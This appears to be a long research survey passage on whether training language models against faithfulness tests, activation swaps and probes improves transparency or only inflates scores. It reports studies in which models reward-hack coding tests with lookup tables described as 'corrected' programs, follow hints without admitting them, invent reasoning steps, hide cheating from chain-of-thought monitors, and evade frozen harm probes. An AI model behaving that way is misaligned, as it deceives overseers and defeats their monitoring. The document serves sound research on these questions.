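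Accuracy on whole inputs, which all three studies from 2023 and 2024 measured, can't distinguish repair from coaching, because equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words. A more direct check would estimate Covert and colleagues' average over whole reviews, for example by generating many natural reviews that fit "I this movie. The". If masked training is a repair, the classifier's confidence on the text with gaps should move toward that average. The fully masked texts come close to this check, but only for the case in which no words remain.

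Researchers could also replace the highlighted words with others, for example by changing "The acting is great" to "The acting is ordinary". They would train two copies of a classifier, one with masked texts and one without, and test which copy's attributions better predict how such edits change its output. If masked training improved only the erasure score, the copy trained with masked texts would do no better on this test. In a variation, researchers could plant a cue in the training data, such as a rating that always determines the label, and check whether the erasure score favors explanations that highlight it. None of the three studies reports either experiment, or a test of whether people could use the explanations to predict a model's decisions.

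Brocki and Chung came closest to a controlled comparison, because they trained the same kind of classifier with and without blanked pixels and published both sets of scores. But they evaluated the explanations of both versions only by blanking pixels, which one version had been trained on.

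## Experiments that train language models to pass tests of their written reasoning

Just as masked training gives a classifier practice with the altered texts in an erasure test, developers can give a language model practice with tests of its chain of thought. Some train the model to mention hints, and others change training so that answers depend more on the written reasoning. A higher score afterwards may mean that the reasoning describes more accurately what produced the answer, or that the model has learned to write the sentence that scores well on the test.

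### Scores for the path from prompt to answer

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) treat a chain of thought as a path that information takes from the prompt to the answer. Suppose a prompt asks for 12 × 13 and adds that a Stanford professor guessed 146. The model writes "12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 3 = 36, so the total is 156", and then answers 146. The professor's guess influenced the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

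On this view, a faithful chain needs three properties. It is sufficient if someone who reads only the chain can work out the answer, complete if reading the prompt too would give that person no more information about the answer, and necessary if changing the chain would change the answer. None of these properties guarantees the others. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a chain that leads to it, so the chain is sufficient but unnecessary. Or it may use a chain that leaves out an important hint, so the chain is necessary but incomplete.

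Write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain and $A$ for the answer. The sufficiency score is the uncertainty, or entropy, of a separate model $q$ that reads only the chain:

$$\text{sufficiency score} = H_q(A \mid C)$$

Lower scores are better, and zero means that $q$ assigns all its probability to one answer. In the example, $q$ would put it all on 156, even though the model answered 146. The chain would therefore score well, and sufficiency alone would not detect the shortcut.

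Two further scores use masks. A language model computes each word by reading from earlier words, and a mask can block some of those connections. One mask hides the prompt from the answer, and another hides the chain. If $p$ is the model's distribution over possible answers and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, with zero for identical ones, then

$$\text{masking shortcut score} = D\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big)$$

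$$\text{masking necessity score} = D\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

A chain is complete if its shortcut score is low and necessary if its necessity score is high. In the example, hiding the prompt would probably change the answer from 146 to 156, while hiding the chain would change little, so the chain would be neither complete nor necessary.

The last pair of scores hides nothing. Write $g_t$ for how strongly the model's answer would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent word $t$. The scores are the prompt's share and the chain's share of the total:

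$$\text{gradient shortcut score} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t} \qquad \text{gradient necessity score} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

Gradients avoid the unfamiliar inputs that masking creates, but they only describe the effect of tiny changes to the input. The necessity score also adds up the shares of all the words in the chain of thought, so a longer chain could raise the score through length alone.

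To validate the scores, Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on difficult science questions, using only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Four language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency score and both gradient scores also ranked Qwen higher. The masking necessity score wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher, by a statistically significant margin, possibly because neither model had learned to answer with its reasoning hidden and the mask therefore put both out of distribution.

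The masking shortcut score became unstable once a model was almost certain of its answers, which is common after reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the gradient scores. Their validation of these scores is weak, because a coin toss would rank two models correctly half the time. The validation also treats mentioning a hint as the standard of faithfulness, so any fault in hint tests would affect it too.

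### Training that resembles the scores

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program rewards the correct ones, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. Jia, Benton and Easley kept the same method of generating and rewarding responses but tried four changes to how the algorithm adjusts the weights. None of these changes rewards the model for mentioning a hint, but each resembles at least one of the scores.

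| Intervention | What changes while the weights are adjusted | Closest score |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer cannot read the prompt directly | Masking shortcut score |
| Gradient mask | The answer can read the prompt, but training cannot strengthen those connections directly | Masking shortcut score, less closely |
| CoT Gradient | Only positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to weight changes | Gradient scores |
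| FACT | A small, deliberately harmful disturbance alters the prompt's internal representation | Gradient shortcut score |

The update mask is the closest equivalent to masked training. It blocks the same connections as the masking shortcut score, so the model practices answering under the exact conditions in which it is scored. As with masked training, a better score could mean that training repaired the model, or that the model learned a skill it uses only when those connections are blocked.

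CoT Gradient resembles the gradient scores less closely. The scores measure how much the answer responds to each word, while CoT Gradient determines which positions in the text may change the weights. FACT may be closer to the gradient shortcut score, because training a model to withstand small disturbances to the prompt should make it less sensitive to the prompt, and that sensitivity is the score's numerator.

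These differences allow a cross-check, in which an intervention is scored by a method it does not imitate. On arithmetic problems, the update mask improved the gradient scores, and the masking shortcut score generally separated the interventions, including those that use no mask, from ordinary training. A habit that appears only when a mask is applied would not explain both results. However, all these scores rely on the same idea of faithfulness, so their agreement cannot show that the idea is right.

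### From the trained task to unfamiliar hints

The arithmetic experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and added a Stanford professor's guess to each problem. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly copied wrong guesses, while the guessed number rarely appeared in its reasoning. All four interventions made the number appear substantially more often. This is a crude measure, because a model can write the number without attributing it to the professor, for example by presenting it as the result of an invented calculation.

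A stronger check changed the hint in either the prompt or the chain, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number, and compared how far the answer shifted. With ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the copy in the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the copy in the chain mattered about as much or more, while FACT gave less consistent results. A model that copied the professor's number into the chain without using it would fail this check. But the training interventions were designed to weaken the direct path from prompt to answer, so the check is still close to what the training targeted.

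The code repair experiment is less closely related, because its training did not address how to describe a solution. Larger Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, received faulty programs and a few visible tests, and were rewarded for passing those tests. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. It often wrote a lookup table, a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers.

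After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the table. The gradient mask did no better, although it had helped on arithmetic. The other three interventions made the table appear in the reasoning much more often, and a language model acting as judge found the same pattern. However, the main measure counts the table as revealed whenever the reasoning contains the lookup code, however the reasoning describes it. In a published example, the models trained with these three interventions wrote out the table but called it a "corrected version" of the program. A reader who trusts that description might miss the trick unless they check the code.

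The scores partly matched this behavior. The gradient shortcut score fell for the three interventions that exposed the table and stayed high for the gradient mask, which failed to expose it. But the gradient necessity scores did not correctly rank the three successful interventions. They were highest for the update mask and FACT, although CoT Gradient exposed the table most consistently.

The best evidence of transfer comes from Jia, Benton and Easley, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems, with and without CoT Gradient, and added wrong hints only in testing. The two versions were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Under ordinary training, the share of hint-driven answers in which the model acknowledged the hint fell steadily. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgment stayed stable, and a looser count of implicit mentions rose to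 about 90%.

The training contained no phrase from hint tests, so a memorized phrase cannot explain this result. However, part of the benefit came from avoiding a loss, and the training made the model's reliance on hints easier to see without reducing it. The researchers did not try the two masks here because masking long texts takes too much computation.

### Using a score as a reward

A more direct approach is to reward the model for a high faithfulness score. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with several existing scores, including two that cut the written reasoning short and measure the effect on the answer. They trained Gemma 3 4B on a logic puzzle and a number game, then tested it on five other kinds of problem. The original model solved 37.0% of the new problems, and a reward for correct answers alone raised that to 41.8%. Adding either truncation score to the reward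 lowered it to 34.2%.

Yu and colleagues report that using existing scores as rewards can make reasoning less informative and reduce exploration and self-correction. This is like the reallocation that Koretz describes in schools, because the score rewards one aspect of good reasoning and other aspects suffer. A model could also raise a truncation score by saving the decisive step for the end of its chain of thought, without relying on the chain any more than before.

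Their own reward shuffles the steps instead of removing them. If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the words in the answer, given the question and chain $s$, and $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$ are shuffled copies of the chain, the score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\tilde{s}^{(j)}\big)$$

A high value means the answer depends on the order of the steps. With this reward, accuracy on the new kinds of problem reached 46.8%. In a separate test, the model acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with 20.2% for the best other method.

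The result on the hint test is encouraging because that test differs from both the shuffling and the training puzzles. But the model still didn't acknowledge the hint in two thirds of the answers that were driven by it. Also, a frozen copy of the original model calculates $F$, so the score measures how much that copy depends on the order of the steps. The trained model may use its own chain differently.

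### Training on hints

Verbalization fine-tuning is much closer to the hint test. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted models to admit to reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. They used multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of cue that pointed to wrong answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two of them. One cue marked an option with a black square, and the other forced the model to start from a wrong answer.

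When a cue changed Llama's answer but went unmentioned in its reasoning, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, edited the reasoning Llama had given without the cue so that it admitted the cue's influence. The edited reasoning is right that the cue mattered, because removing the cue changed the answer. But Claude had no information about the computation inside Llama, so it made up the account of how the cue mattered, in phrases such as "I'm drawn to consider".

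After fine-tuning, the share of cue-driven answers that mentioned the cue's influence rose from 1% to 54% on the two trained cues and from 8% to 43% on the five cues left out of training. Most of the gain therefore transferred to new cues, though Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that those cues are fairly similar to the trained ones.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a flawed reward that favored the wrong answers the cues pointed to. This stage used all seven cues, so the five left out of fine-tuning were no longer new to the model. Afterward, nearly every answer followed the cue. The fine-tuned model admitted the influence of those five cues 94% of the time, compared with 11% for a model that had skipped fine-tuning. In another run, the researchers kept three cues out of both stages, and the model admitted their influence 74% of the time. This 74% rate is the best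 measure of transfer after reinforcement learning, and it is a moderate drop from 94%.

The 94% figure is less informative than it looks because, when almost every answer follows the cue, a model can pass by admitting influence every time, regardless of what it relied on. Late in training, this model came close to doing so. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influenced and uninfluenced answers, peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%, where 50% is chance. The admissions also became vaguer, often just "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", and similar phrases appeared in answers to questions without any cue.

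The results before reinforcement learning are better evidence. On the five new cues, when a cue had not influenced the fine-tuned model, the model avoided falsely saying that it had in 97% of cases. It could not have done this by repeating the same admission regardless of the cue's effect. However, it still failed to admit the influence in more than half of the cases where a cue had influenced it.

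### Training on predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built protection against indiscriminate admissions into the training. A second model, the simulator, reads the model's answer and reasoning on a question with a cue and predicts what the model would answer without it. Training favors reasoning that makes the prediction correct. The reasoning must therefore admit influence when the cue changed the answer and deny it otherwise. Their main score is the geometric mean

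$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A model that always admits influence has a specificity of zero, so its G-mean is zero too.

They trained on six cues and kept six others for testing. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% with less than 3% false alarms. For the cues kept for testing, the G-mean of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than Llama 3.1 8B, doubled from 35% to 70%. The method also transferred to new subjects. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions gave these results:

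| Questions | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, the trained subject | 51% | 79% |
| School science | 55% | 90% |
| Everyday ethics | 36% | 64% |
| Medical examinations | 25% | 72% |

Training transferred poorly for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. Training on four such cues fitted the training questions perfectly, but the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on new questions with the same cues.

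Hase and Potts also trained models separately on broader changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. On two of the five datasets, the simulator's advantage from reading the reasoning grew slightly, from 1.5 percentage points to 2.4 and 3.0. On two others, the simulator improved because the model's answers became more predictable, with no help from the reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, it did not improve. Neither training on cues nor training on these broader changes transferred to the other.

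Another experiment suggests why. The researchers moved the cue into the second question, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue it could not see would affect its answer. It had to guess which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess did not help the simulator. In the usual test, the prompt shows which factor matters. Transparency also requires people to be able to predict behavior when they don't know in advance what will change, and the gains in that case were small.

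The wording of the training examples adds to the concern about coaching. When a chain failed, the model rewrote it under instructions to argue strongly for the answer it gave without the cue, then state that it would change its answer because of the cue. One trained model followed this form exactly on a legal question, reasoning to option A and then saying it would "defer to his judgment" (the professor's) and choose B.

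The statement can still be true despite its fixed form. To score well, the model must still distinguish cues that change its answer from cues that do not. Training may also have changed how the model decides, so that it now works out its own answer first and then defers in writing. The written reasoning would then be faithful because the decision process had changed to match it. Removing the sentence about deferring and checking whether the answer returns to A would help distinguish such a change from a memorized format.

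The reward can also make a model easier to predict by making it more suggestible. Reasoning counts five times as much in training when the simulator would have been wrong without it, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the answer. The extra weight therefore encourages the model to follow cues as well as to admit following them. Hase and Potts chose five because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

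Both training methods leave open what happens if developers also punish the behavior that the model admits. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, a 2026 paper by Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues on when it is safe to optimize a chain of thought, lists three possibilities in its title. Turpin and colleagues' reward was close to orthogonal, because it depended on the answer and not on the admission. A penalty for admitted cheating would conflict with a reward for successful cheating. Turpin and colleagues advise against training on the verdicts of a system that monitors the reasoning, citing work by Baker and colleagues in which enough of this training produced models that still cheated but no longer showed it in their reasoning.

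### Whether a mention is the right target

If hint tests measure faithfulness badly, training a model to pass them may do little to make it more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false, and they support this with a causal test. They took chains written with a hint in the prompt, put them into prompts without the hint, and measured the probability of the hinted answer. In small models tested with the professor hint, these chains raised that probability even when they never mentioned the professor.

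Suppose the professor favors option B, and the model responds by writing several arguments for B and then choosing it. The chain could do well on the information-flow scores, which measure whether the hint's effect passes through the text, because the professor's opinion reached the answer through those arguments. It would still fail the hint test because it never mentions the professor's opinion.

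In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend the stricter standard. They argue that a faithful chain must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, though it need not describe every internal computation. A hint that changes the answer is a causally important factor. In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, they accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but maintain that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

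Written reasoning sometimes includes invented steps as well as omitting real ones. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it.

When a hint decides the answer, the stricter standard is better for judging transparency. A reader who sees only the arguments for B would wrongly expect the model to choose B without the professor's hint. Zaman and Srivastava's evidence shows that such a chain can be part of the model's real process, which matters to someone studying how the model works. But the chain does not help the reader predict what the model will do without the hint.

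The objection applies more strongly to training. Zaman and Srivastava say it is unclear how far verbalization fine-tuning generalizes, because its held-out cues closely match the trained ones. They recommend training models to reveal real influences instead of artificial hints. Grading is another weakness, including in their own study. Measured against human annotations, only 36% of the hint mentions their automated judge reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Their main results held when they kept only chains of thought containing none of the hint's words, but a training method that relied on such a judge could easily reward the wrong sentences.

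Scores also depend on the kind of hint and the model, as Young found, and on how the hint is delivered. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as retrieved emails. Sometimes it was summarized plainly, and sometimes the model had to infer the preference from the emails.

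They counted a chain of thought only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer, since a chain can mention a preference without acknowledging that the answer follows it. All 15 models they tested stated that decision less often when the preference came from a tool or when the model had to infer it. Turpin and colleagues and Hase and Potts placed their cues in the prompt, usually as an explicit suggestion or mark. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a trained model would report a preference that it picked up from someone's emails.

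## Experiments that train on a model's internal activations

Researchers who study a model's activations usually leave the model unchanged and look for an explanation that fits. Some now use the inspection tool to train the model. They may train it on the same activation swaps they later use to score an explanation of it, or penalize it whenever an activation probe detects harmful, dishonest or toxic content.

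### Training a network to fit an explanation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. It starts with a causal model, which is a small program with readable intermediate steps, and a mapping that assigns each step to a group of activations in the network. The trainer uses activation patching to copy one group of activations from a run on a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$, and makes the matching swap in the causal model. The causal model's output then serves as the correct answer for the network:

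$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{causal model's output after the swap},\ \text{network's output after the swap}\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy, or the swap score, is the share of swaps after which the neural network and the causal model it is compared with give the same output. The training objective uses the same swap operation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it has two internal units:

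$$u_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 \qquad\qquad u_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.50\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1. The causal model copies each input into its own step and checks whether both steps are true. The mapping assigns one unit to each step.

| True inputs | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| First only | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
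| Second only | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

All four outputs are correct. Suppose we copy $u_1$ from the run where only the first input is true into the run where only the second is true. Both steps of the causal model are then true, so the causal model outputs "true", but the network's units add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for a score of 81.25%. A single training step on the swap just described raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55, lowers the threshold to about 0.95, and brings the score to 100%. The outputs for the four real inputs stay the same.

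Part of this gain is real, because the causal model describes the new network better. The old main weights added up to only 0.95, so the network got the first case right only because each unit also received 0.05 from the other input. The new network doesn't depend on that contribution. But the failed swap had put the old network in a state that no input can produce, and someone who knew only the causal model would have predicted every ordinary output correctly both before and after the training.

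Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps in the two always have matching effects. The guarantee applies only to the chosen mapping. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that different mappings can yield different results.

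A larger experiment used images made of four handwritten digits, in which the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test images included them. Geiger and colleagues compared several ways of training an image classifier:

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Swap score on training images | Swap score on test images |
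|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Composite images, no activation swaps | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

Swapping only within the same position produced the highest swap score on the training images but almost total failure on the test images. A nearly perfect swap score can therefore be very weak evidence of how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, even if the model was trained on thousands of swaps.

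The full method did much better, and accuracy on whole test images is an independent measure because it involves no swaps. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since moving activations between positions exposes the network to combinations that the training images lacked. Composite images, which Geiger and colleagues made by moving digits between pictures, had nearly the same benefit. They also raised the swap score to 92.0% without any training on activation swaps, which is good evidence that the score can reflect a real change in how a network works.

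Geiger and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a language task, in which BERT judged whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Training on composite sentences gave perfect accuracy but a very low swap score, while training on swaps brought both close to 100% when the mapping used the middle or later layers. They conclude that the swaps are necessary for an interpretable solution. But the model trained on composite sentences may have computed the same intermediate step in a different place from the one they had chosen. In that case, its low score would show that the mapping was wrong, but the causal model could still be right.

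### Components outside the intended circuit

Interchange intervention training swaps only the activations that the mapping assigns to a step, so components outside the mapping can still affect the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three components, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit.

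Suppose the circuit's component holds $3x$, the other two components hold $x$ and $2 - x$, and the network adds all three. The total is always $3x + 2$. Copying the circuit's component from a source run with input $s$ gives $3s + 2$, as the causal model predicts, so the swap score is perfect. But copying the component that holds $x$ from a run with $x = 4$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 5 to 8, so the explanation leaves out a component that the output depends on.

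Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss. It swaps a component $k$ from outside the circuit and penalizes the network if its output differs from $y_b$, the correct output for the base input:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{network's output after swapping } k\big)$$

They compared plain and strict training on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The circuits came from simple programs, such as one that counts how often a word occurs. Both versions reached a swap score of 100%, but with plain training, many components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. With strict training, swapping any one of these components changed the output in at most 9% of cases, and usually in none. Two networks with the same perfect score can therefore differ greatly in how completely the circuit explains them.

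The strict networks had also been trained on these swaps, so Gupta and colleagues tried other perturbations. Replacing a single outside component's activations with their average still had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes had a large effect. In a task that compares the shares of opening and closing symbols in a text, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs.

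They offer two possible explanations. The circuits may not be entirely correct, or zeroing may be a bad test, since many researchers already consider it unreliable. The second explanation fits the strictness loss, which allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output that zeroing then removes. Most of the outside components with large effects did vary little from input to input. However, when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their averages at once, accuracy was zero in one task and between 53% and 100% in the others. In the task with zero accuracy, the network had to output a fraction between 0 and 1, and nearly every answer moved by more than 0.05.

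Swapping outside components one at a time can also miss their effect, because the others can compensate. For later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped each outside component with a probability of 50%, so that many changed at once.

InterpBench supplies networks whose correct circuits are known, so that researchers can check whether automatic methods find them. It doesn't claim that this training makes ordinary models transparent. The training may still affect how the methods compare. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the strict networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until both kinds of swap succeeded every time. The small gradients could explain why two gradient-based methods did worse than one that intervenes on each connection, although a third gradient-based method did about as well.

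### A mapping flexible enough to fit anything

Researchers can also reach a perfect swap score by adjusting the mapping instead of the network. A simple mapping assigns individual activations to each step of the causal model. A more flexible one converts the activations into new variables, swaps some of those, and converts the result back.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this conversion is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be made to fit any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any output. The conversion can then, in effect, identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that lead to that output. This means the conversion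 does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than their theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The causal model had one intermediate step, the order in which the names appear. Flexible mappings reached a swap score of 100% for untrained models with random weights. On another task, comparing pairs of numbers, a small random network scored over 80%.

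Measuring the scores on data held out from the fitting did not expose the problem. Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, gave a more sensible result. For the largest Pythia model, the score these mappings gave rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

That is a good practical reason to prefer linear mappings, but it doesn't show which mapping is right. Networks appear to represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. At a minimum, a perfect score means little if the same kind of mapping also produces a perfect score on an untrained network.

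Interchange intervention training avoids this problem by fixing the mapping in advance, so any improvement must be in the network. Its remaining weakness, which Gupta and colleagues found, is that a fixed mapping may cover only part of what the network does.

### Training against a probe

A probe gives training a much simpler target than a causal model does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for making language models less harmful or more honest. A linear probe computes a score from the activations $h$ at each word, and the penalty depends on that score:

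$$z(h) = w \cdot h + c \qquad\qquad L_{\text{probe}} = \max\big(0,\ 1 + z(h)\big)$$

A positive $z$ means that the probe has detected the unwanted property. The penalty is 3 when $z$ is 2, and zero when $z$ is −1 or lower. The model can eliminate the penalty by no longer producing harmful content, or by shifting its activations along the single direction $w$ that the probe reads while the information behind the harmful answer stays in other directions.

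The researchers began with two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses. In some runs they kept the probes frozen during training, and in others they refitted the probes to the model's changing activations after every training step. A separate part of the training objective discouraged changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

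With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, which suggested that the harmful behavior was gone. But the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which grades the text of the answers from 0 to 1. This is an unusually clear case of score inflation because an outside measure of the same behavior showed that much of it remained.

With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and the models kept at least 95% of their performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The text grader played no part in the penalty, so its scores are good evidence that behavior changed, though not that the new behavior was desirable. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were broken text, especially from Mistral.

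In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, and its responses stayed coherent. The gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers also used the test benchmark to choose which stage of training to report.

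Updating could have been the more dangerous choice for later monitoring. To satisfy a frozen probe, a model has to escape only that probe, whereas a probe that keeps adapting might push the model to remove every trace that a probe could read. The researchers therefore fitted new linear probes from scratch after training. The figures below are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad example above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing:

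| Probes during training | Mistral 7B, harm | Llama 3 8B, harm | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The new probes worked almost as well as before. They also still detected harm in the models trained against frozen probes, so training those models had defeated one probe but not linear probes in general.

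These figures come from held-out examples of the same kind as those used to fit the probes. They show that a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text internally, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch a harmful answer in a new form. Fresh probes can also fail, because researchers have trained models to defeat probes that were not used during that training.

### Why the training method matters

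Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes in two ways on a version of Gemma 3 1B with no safety training. In preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each toxic comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. The model then learned to favor the less toxic of the two. A comparison run used a classifier that read only the text of the responses.

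In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce toxic comments, as it might if a developer trained it on unfiltered posts from social media. Frozen probes added a penalty whenever its activations looked toxic. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's own responses were toxic. Afterward, Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity again and tested the accuracy of probes they had held out of training and of probes they fitted afresh:

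| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes, AUROC | Fresh probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, with a penalty from one or ten probes | 35% | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

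Preference training with probes reduced toxicity by more than a third and left the probes accurate. Supervised fine-tuning with a probe-based penalty lowered toxic responses only from 38% to 35%, and the probes used for the penalty became slightly less accurate.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserves the features that probes detect because the model has to distinguish the responses that the probe scored as better. A simpler explanation for the lack of evasion is that the probe had scored the responses before training began, so the model could not improve those scores by changing its activations. It could only become more likely to write one response than another. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the penalty applied directly to the activations while the rest of the objective rewarded the model for reproducing toxic text, so the model could satisfy both by hiding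 the toxicity from the probe.

Neither account explains why probes lost the most accuracy after training with the text classifier, when nothing in that training rewarded the model for evading probes. That result may be partly noise, because Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once, and they warn that their results are noisy. A model that rarely writes toxic responses also provides few examples for testing a probe.

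The two probe studies are consistent on the main point. A frozen probe that acts directly on activations is a poor training signal, but the same kind of probe can be useful if training can't easily change its inputs or if the probe changes along with the model.

### The dispute over interpretability tools in training

Many people in AI safety think developers should not use interpretability tools in training at all. The best-known version of this rule comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called such training "the most forbidden technique". Under his rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to study that method. Training on the technique would teach the model to defeat it, and developers would lose it when they most needed to know what the model was doing. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop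 ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes this rule together with a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Byrnes agrees with both for straightforward training of language models, but defends an exception. Suppose a system stored its beliefs separately from its desires, and an interpretability tool read the beliefs but influenced only the training of the desires. Training then could not directly distort what the tool reads. Byrnes adds that this protection is incomplete, since a system that happened to find a deception the tool missed would still be rewarded for repeating it.

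Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to guide training. Thomas McGrath argued for this in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Developers now train a model, test it, and adjust the data if they dislike the result. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep. For instance, a model trained on math solutions written in a pirate's voice could learn the math without the voice.

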